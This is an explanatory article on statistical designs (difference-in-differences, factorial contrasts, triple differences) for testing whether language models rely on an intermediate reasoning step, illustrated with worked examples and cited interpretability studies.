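# Difference-in-differences and factorial designs for attributing model behaviour to an intermediate step

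## What a drop in performance does and does not show

Difference-in-differences designs compare one change with another, and factorial designs vary two or more things in every combination within a single experiment. Researchers can use both to test whether a neural network's answer depends on an intermediate step, meaning a value that the network has to compute and use because the input doesn't supply it. For example, a language model, which is a network trained to predict how a text continues, might be given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The right continuation is "8". Neither the prompt nor the answer mentions a spider, but the model probably has to identify the animal as a spider to get from one to the other.

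Asking how many legs a web-spinning animal has is a two-hop question, because answering it takes two steps of recall: from webs to spider, and from spider to eight. The unstated middle item, the spider, is called the bridge entity. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) gives the example of asking for the currency of a named person's country, where the country is the bridge. A model could also produce "8" without the spider step, if "legs" and "webs" appeared near "8" often enough in its training text. To test whether the model uses the bridge, experimenters disturb the network where they suspect the step occurs and observe the effect on the answer.

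### Ways to disturb a step

A network processes its input in a series of layers, each of which outputs a list of numbers called activations. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, call a single one of these numbers a neuron, and anything on the causal path between input and output a mediator. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every word or word fragment of the prompt has a running list of activations called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and writes to it, and the model computes its prediction from the final state. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, while MLP blocks process each position separately. If the model does compute "spider", the result is some pattern in these activations.

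Ablation disables a component by overwriting its activations. The experimenter can replace them with zeros, with their average over many prompts (mean ablation), or with their values on another random prompt (resample ablation). Zero is an arbitrary choice, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, and it can push the model well outside its usual range. A mean stays closer to that range, but it deletes only the information that varies across the prompts. If every prompt were about spiders, the mean would still encode "spider", and the ablation would not remove that information.

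In activation patching, the experimenter saves some activations from a model's run on one prompt and writes them over the corresponding ones during its run on a second prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying from a clean prompt into a corrupted one shows what restores the behaviour, while copying the other way shows what breaks it. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) applied patching to models that do their intermediate reasoning in internal vectors instead of written words. It paired problems that ended in the same input but had different bridge values, and copied activations from one into the other. Patching at the start of the internal reasoning made the model give the other problem's answer in 90.1% of cases. By the fifth internal step the figure was 0.5%, so a patch in the wrong place can make a step that the model uses look unused.

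A concept swap is a narrower intervention. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* estimates, for each word in the vocabulary, the direction in activation space that on average makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later. On the spider prompt, the "spider" direction was active in the middle layers of a Claude model. Swapping the amounts of "spider" and "ant" without changing anything else in the activations changed the top answer from "8" to "6". Over 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps made the predicted new answer the top one in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. The advantage of a swap over ablation is that it predicts one particular wrong answer, here "6", which general damage to the model would seldom produce.

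The last kind of intervention edits the model's written reasoning instead of its activations. When a model writes out its steps before answering, as many do, the bridge entity appears in the text. The experimenter changes "spider" to "ant" in that text, or deletes the sentence, and lets the model continue from there. An internal intervention may do less damage when the model can write out its steps. In the study that included the spider swap, the experimenters also suppressed the most active word directions at each position. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once.

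### Three explanations for one drop

Suppose an experimenter collects a few hundred prompts like the one about webs. In the intact condition, with no intervention, the model answers 80% of them correctly. The experimenter then ablates a component suspected of supplying the bridge entity, and accuracy falls to 40%. The loss, intact accuracy minus accuracy under the intervention, is 40 points. This is a large effect, but it does not by itself show that the component computes "spider" or that the model needs the component to do the task.

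The task may need what the ablation removed, with the 40% that survives coming from guesses, shortcuts, or incomplete removal. But a component can carry several kinds of information at once. The ablated one might also have passed later layers the information that the answer should be a number. If losing that information caused the drop, the task does need the component, but not for anything related to spiders.

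The task may also be fragile. Suppose the model gets any single recall right 89% of the time. A two-hop question requires two correct recalls in a row, so if the errors are independent, the model answers about 80% of these questions correctly. If general damage, not specific to bridge entities, lowers the accuracy of every recall to 63%, two-hop accuracy falls to about 40%, which matches the observed result. Accuracy on single-recall questions falls only to 63%. Two-hop questions lose more accuracy because they depend on two recalls instead of one.

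That arithmetic is hypothetical, but unspecific damage is common enough in practice. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits, the sets of components that an automated method picks out as responsible for a task, for six tasks in five models. They then ablated each circuit and measured every task. With circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, a task lost on average only 0.7 percentage points more from the ablation of its own circuit than from the ablation of another task's circuit. A second method of finding circuits gave 5.4 points. Someone who had ablated only a task's own circuit would have seen a large drop and could easily have taken the circuit for that task's private machinery. (Circuits made of individual neurons did much better on this test, so selective damage is possible. It just cannot be presumed.)

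The comparison itself may also be at fault. Comparing 80% with 40% isolates the missing component's contribution only if the rest of the ablated network still works normally. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm from ablation. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may make later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one, or put them in a state that never occurred in training. To estimate how much of the harm was spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage. In GPT-2-small, on sentences where the model has to name the person who receives an object, this replacement did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing for the median component, and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Since all three methods delete the same information,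 most of the damage from zeroing the median component came from the zeros rather than from the deletion.

The reference score can also be misleading, because experimenters sometimes measure a loss against a run that already contains another edit they believe to be harmless. If the 80% came from such a run and the untouched network would have scored 95%, the real loss is 55 points and the experiment has understated it by 15.

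### A second task and a second intervention

More prompts of the same kind would make the estimate of the 40-point drop more precise, but they would not rule out any of the three explanations. A different kind of observation would help, and the design adds two.

One addition is a matched task, which is as similar as possible to the two-hop (step-dependent) task but can be answered without the step. "The number of wheels on a tricycle is" might work, because it also asks for a small number but takes only one recall. "The number of legs on a spider is" is a riskier choice, even though it looks more similar, because it names the spider. The word-direction swaps described above also work on concepts named in the prompt. For example, exchanging "France" for "China" turned a question about the capital of France into one about the capital of China. An intervention that disrupts the concept "spider"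 wherever it occurs could therefore lower performance on the spider prompt too, even though the model no longer has to infer the animal.

The other addition is a control intervention, a change of the same kind and size as the target intervention but not aimed at the step. For an ablation, the control could be to ablate a random component of the same type, using the same replacement value.

Invented figures show what the additions buy. Let the intact model score 80% on the step-dependent task and 89% on the matched task.

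| If the truth is that ... | Step-dependent task, target intervention | Matched task, target intervention | Step-dependent task, control intervention | Matched task, control intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the task needs the step | 40% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| the task is fragile | 40% | 63% | 40% | 63% |
| the replacement value does the damage | 40% | 45% | 40% | 45% |

The original experiment provides only the first column of figures, which is the same in every row. Adding the matched task alone is not enough, because a fragile task also loses more than its easier partner (40 points against 26), and a reader could mistake that gap for dependence on the step. The control intervention reveals the mistake because it produces the same gap without affecting the step. The control is also not enough without the matched task. If every task relied on a component, the target intervention would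 lower performance on both tasks, while the control would leave both nearly unchanged. Li and Subramani's circuits behaved much like this. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more harm than ablating a random set of equal size and composition, but the harm was not specific to the task.

In a study of word directions, researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the network. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Because the swap changed the answer to one task without disrupting the other, general damage is an unlikely explanation, although the study used only eight passages.

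Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, used a wide set of comparison tasks. They removed one or two dimensions of the activations at a middle layer of two models, and accuracy at judging whether a short argument is valid fell to about chance. Performance on multiplication, word recall and factual questions largely survived. General damage to the models is an unlikely explanation for the drop, because so few dimensions were removed. But the comparison tasks differ from the logic task in many ways besides not requiring logic, so they provide a less controlled comparison than the matched task described above.

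*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) uses both additions. Its prompts list which arrows exist among three points A, B and C. One instruction asks whether a path leads from A through B to C, and another asks only whether a direct arrow runs from A to C. Each fact is relevant to only one of the questions. Mohapatra and Bassett edited the activations over one of the listed facts, moving them from "absent" towards "present" or the reverse, and made the same edit under both instructions. As controls, they shuffled the numbers in the edit and flipped signs at random, which preserves its size but destroys its content. They then subtracted the average effect of these scrambled edits from the effect of the real edit. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the remaining effect on the answer was larger when the question depended on the edited fact. The outcome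 here is a shift in the model's preference between "True" and "False" rather than a loss of accuracy, but the same reasoning applies, and the two tasks are very closely matched because the facts in the prompt stay the same.

In a factorial design, a factor is something the experimenter varies, and its levels are the settings it takes. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these terms with a trial that tested a fish-oil acid and aspirin against bowel polyps. Each drug was a factor with the levels "active" and "placebo", which gave four treatment groups. In the network experiment, the factors are the task (step-dependent or matched) and the intervention (intact, target or control). A cell is one combination of levels, such as the matched task under the target intervention. Two tasks and three intervention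 levels make six cells, and leaving out the control gives the basic 2-by-2 table of four.

The drug trial combined two questions in one study, on the assumption that neither drug changed the other's effect. An experimenter looking for an intermediate step, however, hopes to find that the intervention's effect changes with the task.

A contrast is a weighted comparison of cells. Some weights are positive and others negative, and they sum to zero, so the contrast is zero when all the cells have the same average. The original 40-point drop is a contrast of two cells. The difference-in-differences uses four cells to compare the loss on the step-dependent task with the loss on the matched task. The same six cells allow many other contrasts, and some will look more impressive than others once the accuracies are known, so an experimenter has to say which one is meant to answer the question.

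## The difference-in-differences estimate and how to compute it

The difference-in-differences estimate uses the four cells that don't involve the control intervention. Suppose an experimenter runs 200 step-dependent prompts and 200 matched prompts, each with and without the intervention, and gets the invented results below. The matched task is closer in difficulty to the step-dependent task than in the earlier example.

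| | Intact | Target intervention | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-dependent task | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Matched task | 82% | 74% | 8 points |

Write S for accuracy on the step-dependent task and M for accuracy on the matched task, with 0 for the intact condition and 1 for the intervention. The estimate is

(S0 − S1) − (M0 − M1) = (80 − 40) − (82 − 74) = 32 points.

If general damage lowers performance on the step-dependent task by the same 8 points as on the matched task, the other 32 points of the drop come from disrupting something that only the step-dependent task needs. This condition is the parallel-trends assumption, and whether it holds can depend on the scale used to measure performance.

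Comparing columns instead of rows gives the same answer. The matched task is 2 points ahead in the intact condition and 34 points ahead under the intervention, so the gap grows by 32 points. Someone who looked only at the damaged network would report 34, which includes the 2-point gap that existed before the intervention.

Because each prompt runs twice, the experimenter can also score the loss on each prompt as 1 if a right answer turned wrong, −1 if a wrong answer turned right, and 0 if correctness did not change. The average of these scores is the loss for that task. The separate counts are worth keeping because changes in opposite directions cancel in the average. A loss of 8 points on 200 matched prompts could mean that 16 answers turned wrong and none turned right, or that 56 turned wrong and 40 turned right. In the second case, the intervention disturbed the matched task much more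 than the small net loss suggests.

### The same number from a regression

A regression gives the same estimate and leaves room for further variables, such as the length of the prompt. Label every run with two numbers. "Task" is 1 for a step-dependent prompt and 0 for a matched prompt, and "intervention" is 1 for the disturbed network and 0 for the intact network. Then fit

accuracy = a + b × task + c × intervention + d × (task × intervention).

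The last part is the product term, which equals 1 only when a step-dependent prompt meets the intervention. Four coefficients can reproduce four cell averages exactly, so it is possible to find them by hand. The constant a is the matched task in the intact condition, 82. The step-dependent task starts 2 points lower, so b is −2. The intervention takes 8 points off the matched task, so c is −8. Together these three predict 82 − 2 − 8 = 72 for the remaining cell. The actual figure is 40, so d has to be −32. This is the difference-in-differences with its sign reversed, because the regression describes accuracy while the difference-in-differences compares losses. (A logistic regression, which works in log-odds, would give a different number from the same data.)

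Another convention labels the two levels of each factor −1 and +1. The product of the labels is then +1 in two cells and −1 in the other two, so each cell contributes one d, the interaction coefficient, to the difference-in-differences. The coefficient is therefore a quarter of the difference-in-differences. With labels of −½ and +½, the two are equal.

| Coefficient | 0/1 coding | −½/+½ coding | −1/+1 coding |
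|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 82 | 69 | 69 |
| Task | −2 | −18 | −9 |
| Intervention | −8 | −24 | −12 |
| Product term | −32 | −32 | −8 |

Another variant falls in between. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, switched five changes to a small language model on or off, using −1/+1 coding, and measured the model's prediction error on unseen text. For each pair of changes, the paper reports the average error where the product of their codes is +1 minus the average where it is −1. The largest of these contrasts was about 0.012. Sengupta points out that this means turning one change on alters the benefit of the other by about 0.024, if interactions among three or more changes are negligible. The same calculation for the table of accuracies above gives (40 + 82)/2 − (80 + 74)/2 = −16.

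So the same four accuracies can yield an "interaction" of 32, 16 or 8 points, each correct under its own coding convention. An interaction of 8 in one paper and 32 in another may therefore be the same result. Stating the coding removes the ambiguity, but reporting the four cell averages is more reliable.

The coding does not affect the strength of the evidence for an interaction, because the standard error shrinks by the same factor as the coefficient. It does change what the coefficients on task and intervention measure.

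### Simple effects, main effects and the interaction

A simple effect is the effect of one factor at a single level of the other. In the example, the intervention has two simple effects, a loss of 40 points on the step-dependent task and a loss of 8 on the matched task. Its main effect is their average, a loss of 24 points, and the interaction is their difference, 32 points. The coefficient labelled "intervention" is the simple effect on the matched task under 0/1 coding, but the main effect under −½/+½ coding. Reading the −8 in the first column as the overall effect of the intervention therefore understates that effect by two thirds.

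The main effect provides very little information about the intermediate step, since losses of 24 points on both tasks would produce the same main effect with no interaction. The interaction, in turn, can result from very different losses. An estimate of 32 could come from a loss of 32 points on one task and 0 on the matched task, which is close to ideal. It could also come from losses of 72 and 40, in which case the matched task has lost about half of its accuracy and the network is so damaged that small differences between the tasks could matter a great deal. With losses of 20 and −12, more than a third of the estimate comes from an unexpected improvement on the matched task. Any report of the interaction should therefore include the simple effects.

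Testing the interaction is necessary because separate tests of each loss don't compare the two losses. The loss on the step-dependent task may be statistically significant while the loss on the matched task isn't, but this doesn't show that the damage is specific. With few enough prompts, losses of 12 and 8 points could produce this result, and the 4-point difference between them might easily be due to chance.

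### What the number estimates

The 32 points describe a particular set of 400 prompts. The estimand is the quantity that they are supposed to estimate, and statisticians usually define it with potential outcomes. In Plečko (2024), in *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis*, a potential outcome is the value that a variable would take for a given unit if the treatment had a given setting, whether or not it actually had that setting. The unit in the network experiment is a prompt. Let Y(0) be 1 if the intact network answers the prompt correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y(1) be the same for the network under the intervention. The estimand is

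E[Y(0) − Y(1) | step-dependent] − E[Y(0) − Y(1) | matched],

where E is the average over all prompts of the kind that the sample represents, and the vertical bar means "among".

An experimenter can observe both potential outcomes for every prompt by running it through the network with and without the intervention, using the same weights and the same random numbers. In a drug trial, each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so researchers see only one of the two outcomes and have to infer the other from different patients.

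The difficulty is that the experimenter sets the intervention but can only sort the prompts by task, which appears to the right of the vertical bar. Plečko studies an interaction with the same structure in observational data: the effect of a treatment among people who would ordinarily receive it, minus its effect among people who wouldn't. In one example, the treatment is chemotherapy, which sicker patients are more likely to receive. If chemotherapy worked differently in the two groups, the reason might be the severity of the illness or anything else that differs between them.

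We can't randomly assign whether a prompt needs the intermediate step either. "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" needs the spider step because of its content. Prompts that need a bridge entity may also be longer or mention rarer things. If the ablated component helps the network with long prompts, the difference-in-differences will be positive even though the component has nothing to do with bridge entities. A larger sample doesn't reduce this confounding, but writing the prompts in closely matched pairs does. Mohapatra and Bassett's arrow prompts, where only the instruction changed, leave comparatively little room for it.

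### The economists' version

Economists use the same subtraction for a different problem. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes the usual design as comparing changes over time between a treated group and a control group. Suppose one region raises its minimum wage and its neighbour doesn't. If employment then rises by 1 point in the first region and 3 points in the second, the estimated effect is 1 − 3 = −2 points.

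The first region after the change is the only one of the four cells in that design that is treated. Nobody can observe what employment there would have been without the higher wage, so the economist assumes that employment in the two regions would otherwise have followed parallel paths. The result is an estimate of the average effect of the treatment on the group that received it.

In the network experiment, the experimenter applies the intervention to both tasks and also measures each task without it. The 40-point loss is therefore the effect of the intervention on the step-dependent prompts, with no assumption about parallel paths. No time passes in which something else could change the result, such as a factory closing in one of the regions. The matched task provides an estimate of how much the step-dependent task would have lost if it had not needed the step. Like the economist's counterfactual,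 this loss can't be observed, because a prompt that doesn't need the step is a different prompt. The experimenter therefore needs the parallel-trends assumption to explain why the intervention had an effect, whereas the economist needs it to show that the treatment had an effect at all.

Sawarni and colleagues distinguish identification, the argument that the quantity of interest can be determined from the data under stated assumptions, from estimation, the calculation itself. They scored a language model on both across 174 questions from published research and textbooks. The model named the right type of design in 81% of cases but specified every element of the design correctly in only 38%. In network experiments, the calculation is also the easy part, since it takes only four averages and three subtractions. Nearly all the room for error is in choosing what to subtract.

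### Adding a control intervention

A control intervention tests part of the identification argument. Suppose the experimenter ablates a random component of the same type as the target, and accuracy drops from 80% to 76% on the step-dependent task and from 82% to 78% on the matched task. Accuracy falls by 4 points on both tasks, so the difference-in-differences for the control is zero. The triple difference is the estimate for the target minus the estimate for the control, or 32 − 0 = 32 points.

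The control did not change the result, but it made fragility a less likely explanation. The three invented scenarios from the first section show what happens when the control does change the result.

| If the truth is that ... | Difference-in-differences, target | Difference-in-differences, control | Triple difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| the task needs the step | 39 | 1 | 38 |
| the task is fragile | 14 | 14 | 0 |
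| the replacement value does the damage | −4 | −4 | 0 |

If both interventions share one intact condition, that condition drops out of the triple difference. With T for the target and C for the control, the formula

[(S0 − ST) − (M0 − MT)] − [(S0 − SC) − (M0 − MC)]

reduces to (SC − ST) − (MC − MT), which is (76 − 40) − (78 − 74) = 32. In effect the control intervention has taken the place of the intact condition. An error in the intact scores, such as one from an overlooked edit, cannot affect the triple difference as long as the other four cells are sound. The intact scores are still needed to see how much damage the control does by itself. In a regression with 0/1 coding, each intervention gets its own product term with the task, here −32 for the target and 0 for the control, and the triple difference is the gap between the two coefficients with the sign reversed.

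This estimate needs a weaker assumption than the plain difference-in-differences. General damage may lower performance more on the step-dependent task than on the matched task, as long as the extra drop is the same under both interventions. That is only plausible if the interventions are about equally strong. In the example, the target intervention lowered the matched-task score by 8 points and the control intervention lowered it by 4, so a sceptic could fairly ask for a somewhat stronger control.

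### Specialist heads in a retrieval system

*Think Parallax* (Liu, Bai and Zeng, 2025) used a triple difference to test whether certain attention heads matter more for long chains of facts than for short ones. The system it studied answers questions from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples such as (Honolulu, located in, Hawaii). A retriever picks out facts that seem relevant, and a language model reads them and writes the answer. A one-hop question needs a single fact, while a longer chain might link Barack Obama to his birthplace, Honolulu, and Honolulu to Hawaii.

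The retriever uses a text encoder, a network that turns a question into a list of numbers. Liu and colleagues cut this list into 16 slices, one for each attention head in the last layer, and scored the candidate facts with each slice separately. Some heads contributed mostly to the first step along a chain and others mostly to later steps. They then ablated these specialist heads, and random heads as a control, and measured the change in performance on one-hop questions and on longer ones.

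The triple difference was −0.0184, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0248 to −0.0045 and a p-value of 0.0055. Liu and colleagues count a drop in performance as negative, so the negative estimate means that removing the specialists did extra damage to long chains. If the outcome was a proportion, the extra damage was just under 2 percentage points and could be as little as half a point. They do not report the four drops used to compute the estimate, the performance measure, or the number of questions, so readers cannot tell whether removing the specialists lowered performance on the long questions by 3 points or 30, or how the random ablations affected performance on the short questions.

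A second experiment in the same paper has more complete numbers. The researchers either removed the heads associated with long chains or shuffled the heads so that they no longer lined up with their own slices of the question. The outcome is answer-entity recall, the share of the correct answer that appears among the retrieved facts.

| Condition | One hop | Two hops | Three or more hops |
|---|---|---|---|
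| Intact | 0.959 | 0.926 | 0.763 |
| Long-chain heads removed | 0.958 | 0.777 | 0.501 |
| Heads shuffled | 0.734 | 0.532 | 0.468 |

Removing the long-chain heads lowered the score by 0.1 points on one-hop questions and 26.2 points on the longest ones, a difference-in-differences of 26.1 points. The estimate for two-hop questions is 14.8 points. Both effects are large, but the experiment has no random-head control. The closest substitute is the shuffle, which targets no particular stage and gives estimates of 16.9 points for two hops and 7.0 for three or more. Relative to one-hop questions, shuffling therefore harmed two-hop questions more than the targeted removal did. Shuffling is a poor control because it also severely damaged one-hop retrieval, which the removal hardly affected. Still, the two-hop result could simply mean that two-hop questions are easier to disrupt, an explanation that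 fits the result for the longest chains less well. However, those chains make up only 6.1% of the benchmark's questions, and the researchers chose the heads based on their activity on the same benchmark.

The triple difference is evidence that losing the specialist heads hurts long-chain retrieval slightly more than losing random heads does. This is a weaker claim than Liu and colleagues make when they call the specialist heads "non-substitutable". The experiment tests a retriever's encoder rather than a model that generates answers, and it does not show that any head computes a particular intermediate value such as "Honolulu". Besides having more steps, long questions are also harder to begin with and require the retriever to search a larger part of the graph.

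### Where the design comes from

Psychologists worked out the logic of these comparisons long before language models existed. In the nineteenth century, the physiologist Franciscus Donders timed people on two tasks that he took to differ by one mental operation, and treated the difference in time as the duration of that operation. Saul Sternberg's *The discovery of processing stages* (1969) proposed varying two factors together and looking for effects on average reaction time that do not interact. In a colour-naming test, pale ink might slow people down by 50 milliseconds and a distracting word by 100. If both together slow them by 150, the effects are additive, and the two factors probably act on separate, successive stages. If both together slow them by 220, the factors probably act on the same stage. Sternberg's additive-factor method computes the same contrast as the network experiment,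 but Sternberg was looking for cases where the contrast is zero.

Brain imaging adopted Donders's subtraction method, which has a known weakness. *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (Friston et al., 1996) criticises the assumption of pure insertion, that a researcher can add a component to a task without changing how the other components work. It recommends factorial designs because they can test for the interactions that pure insertion rules out. In its example, a region in the lower temporal lobe responded when people recognised objects, and the response changed markedly when they also had to retrieve the object's name. Retrieving a name did not activate the region by itself, so a simple subtraction would have missed the region's part in naming. Friston (2011) connected this work with Sternberg's and presented interactions as a way to detect context-dependent couplings between brain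 areas.

The study of neural language models took the same two-by-two contrast from linguistics. In *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018) asked whether recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, had learned that a word like "what" requires an empty slot, or gap, later in the sentence. They crossed the presence of "what" with the presence of the gap. An asterisk marks an ungrammatical sentence.

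| | Slot filled | Slot empty |
|---|---|---|
| With "that" | I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. | *I know that the lion devoured at sunrise. |
| With "what" | *I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. | I know what the lion devoured at sunrise. |

The outcome was surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a word. Wilcox and colleagues took the change in surprisal from "that" to "what" when the slot was filled, and subtracted the change when it was empty. A positive result means that "what" makes a filled slot more surprising, relative to an empty one, than "that" does. A follow-up, *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019), reports a typical value of about 4 bits for simple sentences of this kind, or a factor of 16 in the probabilities. A baseline that predicts each word from only the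 few words before it gave exactly zero.

Wilcox and colleagues also used, in effect, a triple difference. English does not allow a gap in certain positions, called islands, such as inside a clause beginning with "whether". They computed the interaction for sentences with the gap inside an island and for similar sentences with no island, and checked whether it was smaller in the island sentences. For "whether" clauses, it was clearly smaller in the larger of their two networks. In the smaller network, it was lower than in clauses with no introductory word, but the reduction relative to clauses beginning with "that" narrowly missed significance. Neither network had learned the restriction on gaps inside the subject of a clause.

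These experiments vary the input but not the network, so they can show that its predictions depend on a combination of "what" and a gap, but not which components carry the information from one to the other. *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024) came closer to intervening on the network by comparing the smaller network with versions given extra training examples of particular constructions. To locate the dependency inside a network, an experimenter would have to ablate a component, rerun the four sentences, and check whether the interaction shrinks more than it does after a control ablation.

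## Establishing that a task needs the intermediate step

The difference-in-differences compares a task that needs the intermediate step with one that doesn't, but the experimenter can't tell from the accuracies whether the two tasks are labelled correctly. If a model can answer the question about web-spinning animals without working out that the animal is a spider, the "step-dependent" task doesn't depend on the step, and a positive estimate must have some other cause.

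### Required, represented, used and indispensable

"The model needs the spider step" can mean four things. One is that the task logically requires the step, which depends on what the solver already knows. Someone who knows only that spiders spin webs and that spiders have eight legs has to combine the two facts, while someone who has memorised "web-spinning animals have eight legs" can answer from that fact alone. We therefore can't tell from the question alone whether a language model needs the step, because it has learned from far more text than anyone can check.

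Another meaning is that the network represents the step, so that an observer can recover "spider" from its activations. The usual tool for this is a probe, which is a direction or small classifier fitted to detect one chosen value. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* points out that a probe may recover information that a model encodes but doesn't use.

A network uses the intermediate step if its answer depends on the value it computes there. The spider-to-ant swap is evidence that the model uses the step, because the model's answer changed to the number of legs on an ant.

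The intermediate step is necessary if the network couldn't have answered without it. A network might use the step "spider" but also have memorized the answer, or have a backup pathway that takes over when the usual one fails. Ablating the step could then leave accuracy unchanged even though the intact network had used it.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
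| The task requires the step | Control over which facts the model has learned | The model knows the answer as a single fact |
| The network represents the step | A probe recovers the value | The network carries the value without using it |
| The network uses the step | Replacing the value changes the answer to match | The replacement contains the answer itself |
| The step is indispensable | Removing the value makes the answer fail | The removal damages something else, or leaves a copy behind |

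If the design's assumptions hold, an ablation that produces a positive difference-in-differences supports the claim that the model uses the intermediate step. Any evidence that the step is indispensable is limited to the prompts that the model got wrong after the ablation.

### How a two-hop question can lose a hop

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, give the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" The bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. Web text probably includes sentences that link the song directly to Ono, so a model trained on it may have memorised the answer to the whole question. The model could also reach the answer by association, because "spouse" makes a person's name likely and "Imagine" makes Ono's more likely than most.

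A subtler shortcut came up when Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked outside experts to comment on its workspace study. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, include Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda considers a prompt asking for the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model might register a general "Frenchness" from the word "champagne", register separately that the answer should be a capital city, and add the two together to get "Paris". It would then have no need to identify France before looking up the capital. A probe might well find "France" in the activations, since Frenchness is a large part of it, but the answer wouldn't depend on a step of recall that goes through France. (Nanda thinks this account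 is unlikely for the prompts in the study, for reasons that come up below.)

Such shortcuts change what the difference-in-differences measures. In the earlier example, the step-dependent task lost 40 points and the matched task lost 8. Suppose that the model answers half of the supposedly step-dependent prompts by association, and that these lose the same 8 points as the matched task.

| Step-dependent prompts | Number | Intact | Target intervention | Loss |
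|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered through the bridge entity | 100 | 80% | 8% | 72 points |
| Answered by association | 100 | 80% | 72% | 8 points |
| All | 200 | 80% | 40% | 40 points |

The estimate of 32 points is then an average of 64 points for prompts where the model uses the bridge entity and zero for the rest. If the model answered nine prompts in ten by association, the estimate would be 6.4 points. An experimenter might conclude that the component has little to do with bridge entities, even though its effect would still be 64 points on the prompts where the model used one.

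### Two-hop questions about invented facts

Researchers disagreed for some time about whether language models can take two steps of recall without writing anything down. Yang and colleagues (2024), among others, found that models often fail a two-hop question even when they can answer both of its halves. The successes were hard to interpret because models could have memorised many of the answers, and it is difficult to search an entire training corpus for every sentence that might reveal one.

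Balesni and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing 693 sets of facts. Each set names a person, their spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in Showing. They then fine-tuned four models, giving them further training on these facts. The models were Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

For 450 of the sets, the training data contained the single facts and the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered once with the reasoning written out and once without it. The models could learn the general skill of combining facts from these examples. For the other 243 sets, the training data contained only the single facts, and the two-hop questions were kept for the test. With 30 wordings of each question, there were 68,580 training examples. If a model gives the right city for one of the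 243 sets, it can't have memorized the answer, because no document linked that person to that city.

All four models learned the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was at chance. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also measure how well the models predicted the correct answers. Both models predicted them about as badly as they predicted answers shuffled at random among the questions, so there was no sign of partial success that accuracy would miss.

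Balesni and colleagues tried two ways of helping the models combine the facts. A transformer runs through its layers once for each word it produces, so it has to recall the spouse in an earlier layer than the spouse's birthplace. If it had stored the facts in the wrong order, it couldn't combine them. The researchers trained only roughly the first 12 layers of Llama on the marriages and only the next 12 on the birthplaces, but the models still failed. The wrong order couldn't fully explain the failure anyway, because facts scattered evenly over the layers would be in the right order about half the time, which would give an accuracy of around 50%. The researchers also tried rewarding the model during training for representing the bridge entity in layer 10 of 32, at the point where the question finishes describing it, but this failed too.

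Other combinations of facts gave different results.

| Facts to be combined | Where the model learned them | Two-hop answers without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Two invented facts | Separate fine-tuning documents | Chance level |
| Two invented facts | The same fine-tuning document | Succeeds |
| Two invented facts | The test prompt itself | Succeeds |
| One invented and one real fact | Fine-tuning and original training, respectively | Succeeds |

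In an example of the last kind, the model learns from fine-tuning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, and then often answers correctly when asked who created Kevin's favourite programming language. It had already learned who created Python, but none of its training text connected that person with Kevin.

Balesni and colleagues warn from this of two possible errors. Testing only real facts can produce a spurious success, where a model seems to combine two facts but is relying on memory, or on the two having appeared together in its training data. If researchers test only invented facts, they may see a spurious failure, caused by the artificial way the model was taught, and conclude that models can't take two steps internally. That conclusion would be dangerous for anyone hoping that models must write down their reasoning where humans can check it.

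Questions that combine two invented facts from separate documents are the most likely to require the intermediate step, but they are useless for an ablation experiment because the intact model is already at chance and has no accuracy to lose. Questions that combine an invented fact with a real one are more promising, because the model can answer them and can't have memorised the answers. When both facts appear in the same document, it is less certain that the model needs the step. For example, a document that mentions Russ, Hay and Showing could let the model link Russ with Showing directly.

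### Replacing the step in two-hop questions

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses real facts, so it can't rule out memorisation in the same way. Its main evidence is that replacing the bridge entity changes the answer to one that fits the replacement. If the model had memorised "8" as the answer to the web question, swapping "spider" for "ant" should not have produced "6". On the 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps succeeded in 70% of trials with each of Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and in 54% with Haiku 4.5.

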